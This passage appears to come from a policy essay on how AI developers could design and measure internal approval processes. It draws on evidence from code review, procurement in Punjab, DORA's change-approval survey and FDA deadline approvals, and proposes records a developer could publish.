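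The most serious mistakes at an AI developer may be even harder to notice. Customers notice within minutes when a bug crashes a website, but if an engineer loosens a filter on training data, the next model may learn something dangerous while every program keeps running normally.

The study's clearest lesson for approval rules is that human review capacity grows slowly. Suppose an AI developer has 2,000 changes a month and 50 reviewers, who can each properly examine 40. If changes grow 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grows by half, as at this firm, 75 reviewers can examine 3,000 of 6,200 changes. The other 3,200, more than half, would wait, get a cursory look or go through unreviewed.

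He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that nobody reads any more. For an AI developer, the first recommendation means defining the lowest approval tier before a review backlog forms. The firm in the study began approving some changes automatically late in the period, when reviewers were already overloaded.

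### More freedom for procurement officers in Pakistan

The best experimental evidence that approval can do more harm than good comes from government purchasing. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought ordinary supplies for public offices. An accountant's office had to approve their spending before the government paid.

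The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy, some performance pay and some both, while the rest worked under the old rules. Officers with more autonomy received money they could spend without prior approval, and the accountants could ask them only for documents on a fixed list. Performance pay rewarded officers for getting good value.

Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9 per cent without lowering quality. An office that used to pay 100,000 rupees for its paper and pens would have paid about 91,000.

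The gain was larger where the accountants who had been supervising the officers tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Officers with autonomy spent more time on procurement, but this lowered prices only where the accountants had been causing delays. The accountants lost little by waiting, but a supplier who expects to wait months for payment has good reason to charge more.

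Performance pay had little effect overall and worked only where the accountants did not delay approvals. An officer who cannot get a purchase approved has little chance to earn a bonus for buying well. An AI company could make the same mistake by rewarding a team for careful, timely work while an executive leaves the team's requests unread.

The random assignment makes the 9 per cent figure fairly convincing. The comparison between slow and prompt accountants is weaker, because the researchers did not assign accountants to officers at random, and places with slow accountants may differ in other ways.

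The experiment also provides little evidence about rare disasters. An officer who overpays for paper wastes little money, and the researchers could compare the price and quality of the goods directly. Suppose autonomy saves an AI developer 9 per cent on 1,000 experiments costing $10,000 each, or $900,000 in total. One extra accident costing $1 million would wipe out that saving, and the developer might easily run all 1,000 experiments without discovering that the risk had risen.

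VoxDev's *Autonomy* concludes that elaborate checks before purchases probably do more harm than good in many places, and suggests combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. The experiment did not test that combination, because it varied officers' autonomy and pay but not the strictness of later audits. The suggestion fits Olken's finding that the threat of an audit reduced missing spending on Indonesian roads, but the two separate results don't show how the combination would perform.

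### Outside approval of software changes

DORA, a research programme on software development at Google, asked about approval in its 2019 survey, *Accelerate State of DevOps*. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to belong to the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that this requirement was associated with fewer failed changes.

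The first result follows partly from how DORA measures performance. The measure includes how often and how quickly a team puts changes into use, and a team that waits for a monthly board meeting will score worse on both. The failure rate is more informative, because approval is supposed to lower it.

But the survey cannot establish that approval failed to help. After a serious outage, a bank may set up an approval board because its software is fragile. If the board cuts the bank's failure rate from 20 per cent to the industry average of, say, 15, a later survey would show no difference between the bank and an average company without one. Respondents also described their own organisations, and someone who resents the approval process may remember its drawbacks better than its benefits.

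DORA's explanation for the result is still plausible. If approval is slow, teams save up their changes and submit them together, and when something breaks, engineers have to work out which change caused it. Research teams could respond to slow approval in the same way, by putting a new data source, a looser filter and an extra training environment into one request. That request would be harder to review, and anyone investigating the model's behaviour later would struggle to identify the cause.

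DORA recommends automated tests and peer review of changes during development. But at the firm He et al. studied, peer reviewers could not keep up either, so replacing a slow board with peer review helps only if the peers have time.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Haste can also do harm, and the best-known evidence comes from drug regulation. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the FDA has worked to deadlines. By 2008 it promised to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives an average review time of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. Patients who needed an effective new drug could therefore get it more than a year earlier.

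Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn investigated whether this speed had drawbacks. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they examined the approval times of all the new molecular entities (a type of new drug) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, looking for changes after the deadlines took effect.

Their first results appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely as other drugs to be withdrawn later or need serious safety warnings, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*. One of them was the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

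The comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved well before the deadline and drugs it approved after the deadline. This makes it less likely that drugs approved at the deadline caused more problems because they were harder to assess. If that were the reason, the drugs approved after the deadline should have been even harder to assess and caused at least as many problems. They may have caused fewer because reviewers took the extra time they needed.

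The FDA disputed the analysis from the start. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal, and FDA economists later found errors in the data. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes and published revised figures, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He said that the conclusions still held and that the FDA's own records also contained errors.

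In the revised figures, about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, or 15 per cent, had a severe safety problem. With so few cases, the underlying risk could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 24 per cent, and a few wrong approval dates could change the rate considerably. If four of the 13 turned out to have been approved at some other time, the rate would fall to 11 per cent. The original claim of a four- to fivefold difference should therefore no longer be given much weight, though the corrected study still gives some reason to worry about decisions made just before a deadline.

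The FDA could refuse to approve a drug, and no law required it to meet the deadline. If deadlines still led reviewers to approve drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer, reviewers need both the freedom to say no and the ability to ask for more time without being blamed for missing a target.

### When waiting hurts and when haste does

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of decision. In Punjab, approval mainly delayed purchases of ordinary goods, and the accountants had little reason to hurry. In drug regulation, reviewers had a deadline, and their mistakes could harm patients in ways that might not become apparent for years. A frontier developer makes both routine decisions and decisions where a mistake could harm people.

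| Evidence | When people notice a bad decision | Pressure on the approver | Most similar decision at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement in Punjab | Usually soon, from the price and the goods | Little reason to answer quickly | A small purchase or a short, well-contained experiment |
| Code review at a software firm | Often within days, though some defects stay hidden | Too many changes to read | A routine change to research software |
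| Outside approval in the DORA survey | Often soon after the change goes live | Varies | A larger change to an internal system |
| Drugs approved near a deadline | Often years later | A target date | A model release, especially of weights |

GPT-4o's week of safety tests in 2024 most closely resembles the drug reviews. OpenAI's leaders had already chosen the launch date, and most of the people a missed danger would harm were outside the company. The FDA works for the public and does not sell the drugs it reviews, while the executives who approve a model also want to sell it, so the pressure to approve is probably stronger at an AI company. But a company can usually withdraw a model from its own servers faster than a drug regulator can find every patient who has the pills.

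A small research request, such as one to remove duplicate documents, looks more like a purchase in Punjab, and making researchers wait two weeks for permission would probably protect nobody. A tired approver with 200 such requests may also sign them all without reading any, as the reviewers at the software firm may sometimes have done.

Training runs fall in between, because waiting is expensive but stopping a run later may not undo the harm. The procurement and drug results cannot be used to predict how long a review should take, but they do suggest treating the two risks differently. Managers should have to answer routine requests within a day or two, and the company should measure whether they do. For a release or a frontier training run, the company should choose the date after the review is finished, or at least wait by default until reviewers are done.

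### Records a developer would need to publish

Carpenter and the FDA could argue about particular drugs because approvals leave records with dates that both sides can check. Outsiders cannot have a similar argument about AI models without comparable records. The safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September would supply some of them. To measure what its approvals cost and prevent, a developer would need to record at least the following:

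| Record | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| The type of decision, its approval tier and the planned compute | Whether similar requests get similar treatment |
| Dates of the request, the first answer and the final decision | How long teams wait |
| Days spent on changes that reviewers demanded | How much of the delay goes into better safeguards |
| Whether reviewers approved, imposed conditions or refused, or the team withdrew | How strict the review is |
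| Decisions that executives or directors reversed, and in which direction | Whether the higher tiers add anything |
| Later incidents linked to each decision, with their severity judged by another team | Harm that approval failed to prevent |
| Results of random audits, including decisions that needed no approval | Bad decisions that nobody reported |
| A second review of some refused proposals, chosen at random | Good proposals that reviewers wrongly stopped |
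| Dates on which the rules changed | The effect of a new rule |

Without the withdrawn requests, the records would miss many cases where reviewers succeeded without a formal refusal. Companies are probably least likely to record the second review of refusals, because everyone can see an accident after a bad approval, but a useful experiment that was never run leaves no evidence of what it would have found.

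An invented example shows how the records could be used. A developer introduces a stricter review and compares the quarters before and after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 400 | 400 |
| Average wait for reviewers | 2 days | 5 days |
| Average time on changes that reviewers demanded | 1 day | 6 days |
| Requests refused or withdrawn | 8 | 40 |
| Serious incidents after approval | 8 | 4 |

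The average delay has risen from 3 days to 11. Three of the eight extra days were spent waiting, and hiring more reviewers could recover at most those three. The other five were spent on changes that the reviewers wanted, which may be what the new rule was for. Release dates alone don't separate the two kinds of delay.

The fall in incidents could easily be due to chance. If the new rule had no effect, the 12 incidents would still split at least this unevenly between the two quarters nearly 40 per cent of the time. To tell whether the rule reduced incidents, the developer would need several more quarters of data and would have to check that it had not attempted fewer dangerous projects.

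An AI developer could learn more by introducing the rule in one research group at a time and comparing groups under the new rule with groups still under the old one. He and colleagues were able to separate the effect of AI tools from company-wide trends because developers started using them in different months. If all the groups switched on the same day, a new model or a training pause in that month could distort the result.

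For small, reversible changes, an experiment would be better still. The company could randomly send half of them for prior approval and let the rest go ahead, then have auditors check both halves without knowing which was which. If 5 per cent of changes are bad without prior approval and 3 per cent with it, the company would need about 1,500 changes in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A developer that makes 2,000 small changes a month would have enough in six weeks, but auditors who check 100 a month would need two and a half years to examine them all. Delay would be much quicker to measure, because software can record it for every request.

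Nobody should run this experiment with releases or frontier training runs. There are too few of them, and the company would have to let some dangerous ones go ahead without review.

Some of these records would reveal commercial plans. For example, a rival could learn something from the date a company requested permission for a very large run. The developer could publish quarterly totals after a delay of a few months and show the individual records to an outside assessor, who would confirm that the totals were complete.

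Publishing only some of the figures could do harm. He and colleagues warn that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. If a company publishes only its waiting times, managers have a reason to approve requests too quickly. If it publishes only its refusal rate, reviewers can look strict by refusing trivial requests that the team will resubmit the next day. Companies should therefore publish waiting times beside incidents and audit results for the same class of decision.

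A developer makes only a few major releases each year, so it could publish a history of each one, which would be more useful than averages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already has chapters on internal deployment, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. An added page could show when reviewers received the test results, when they first recommended a decision, who made the final decision, and whether the launch date was set before the tests were finished.
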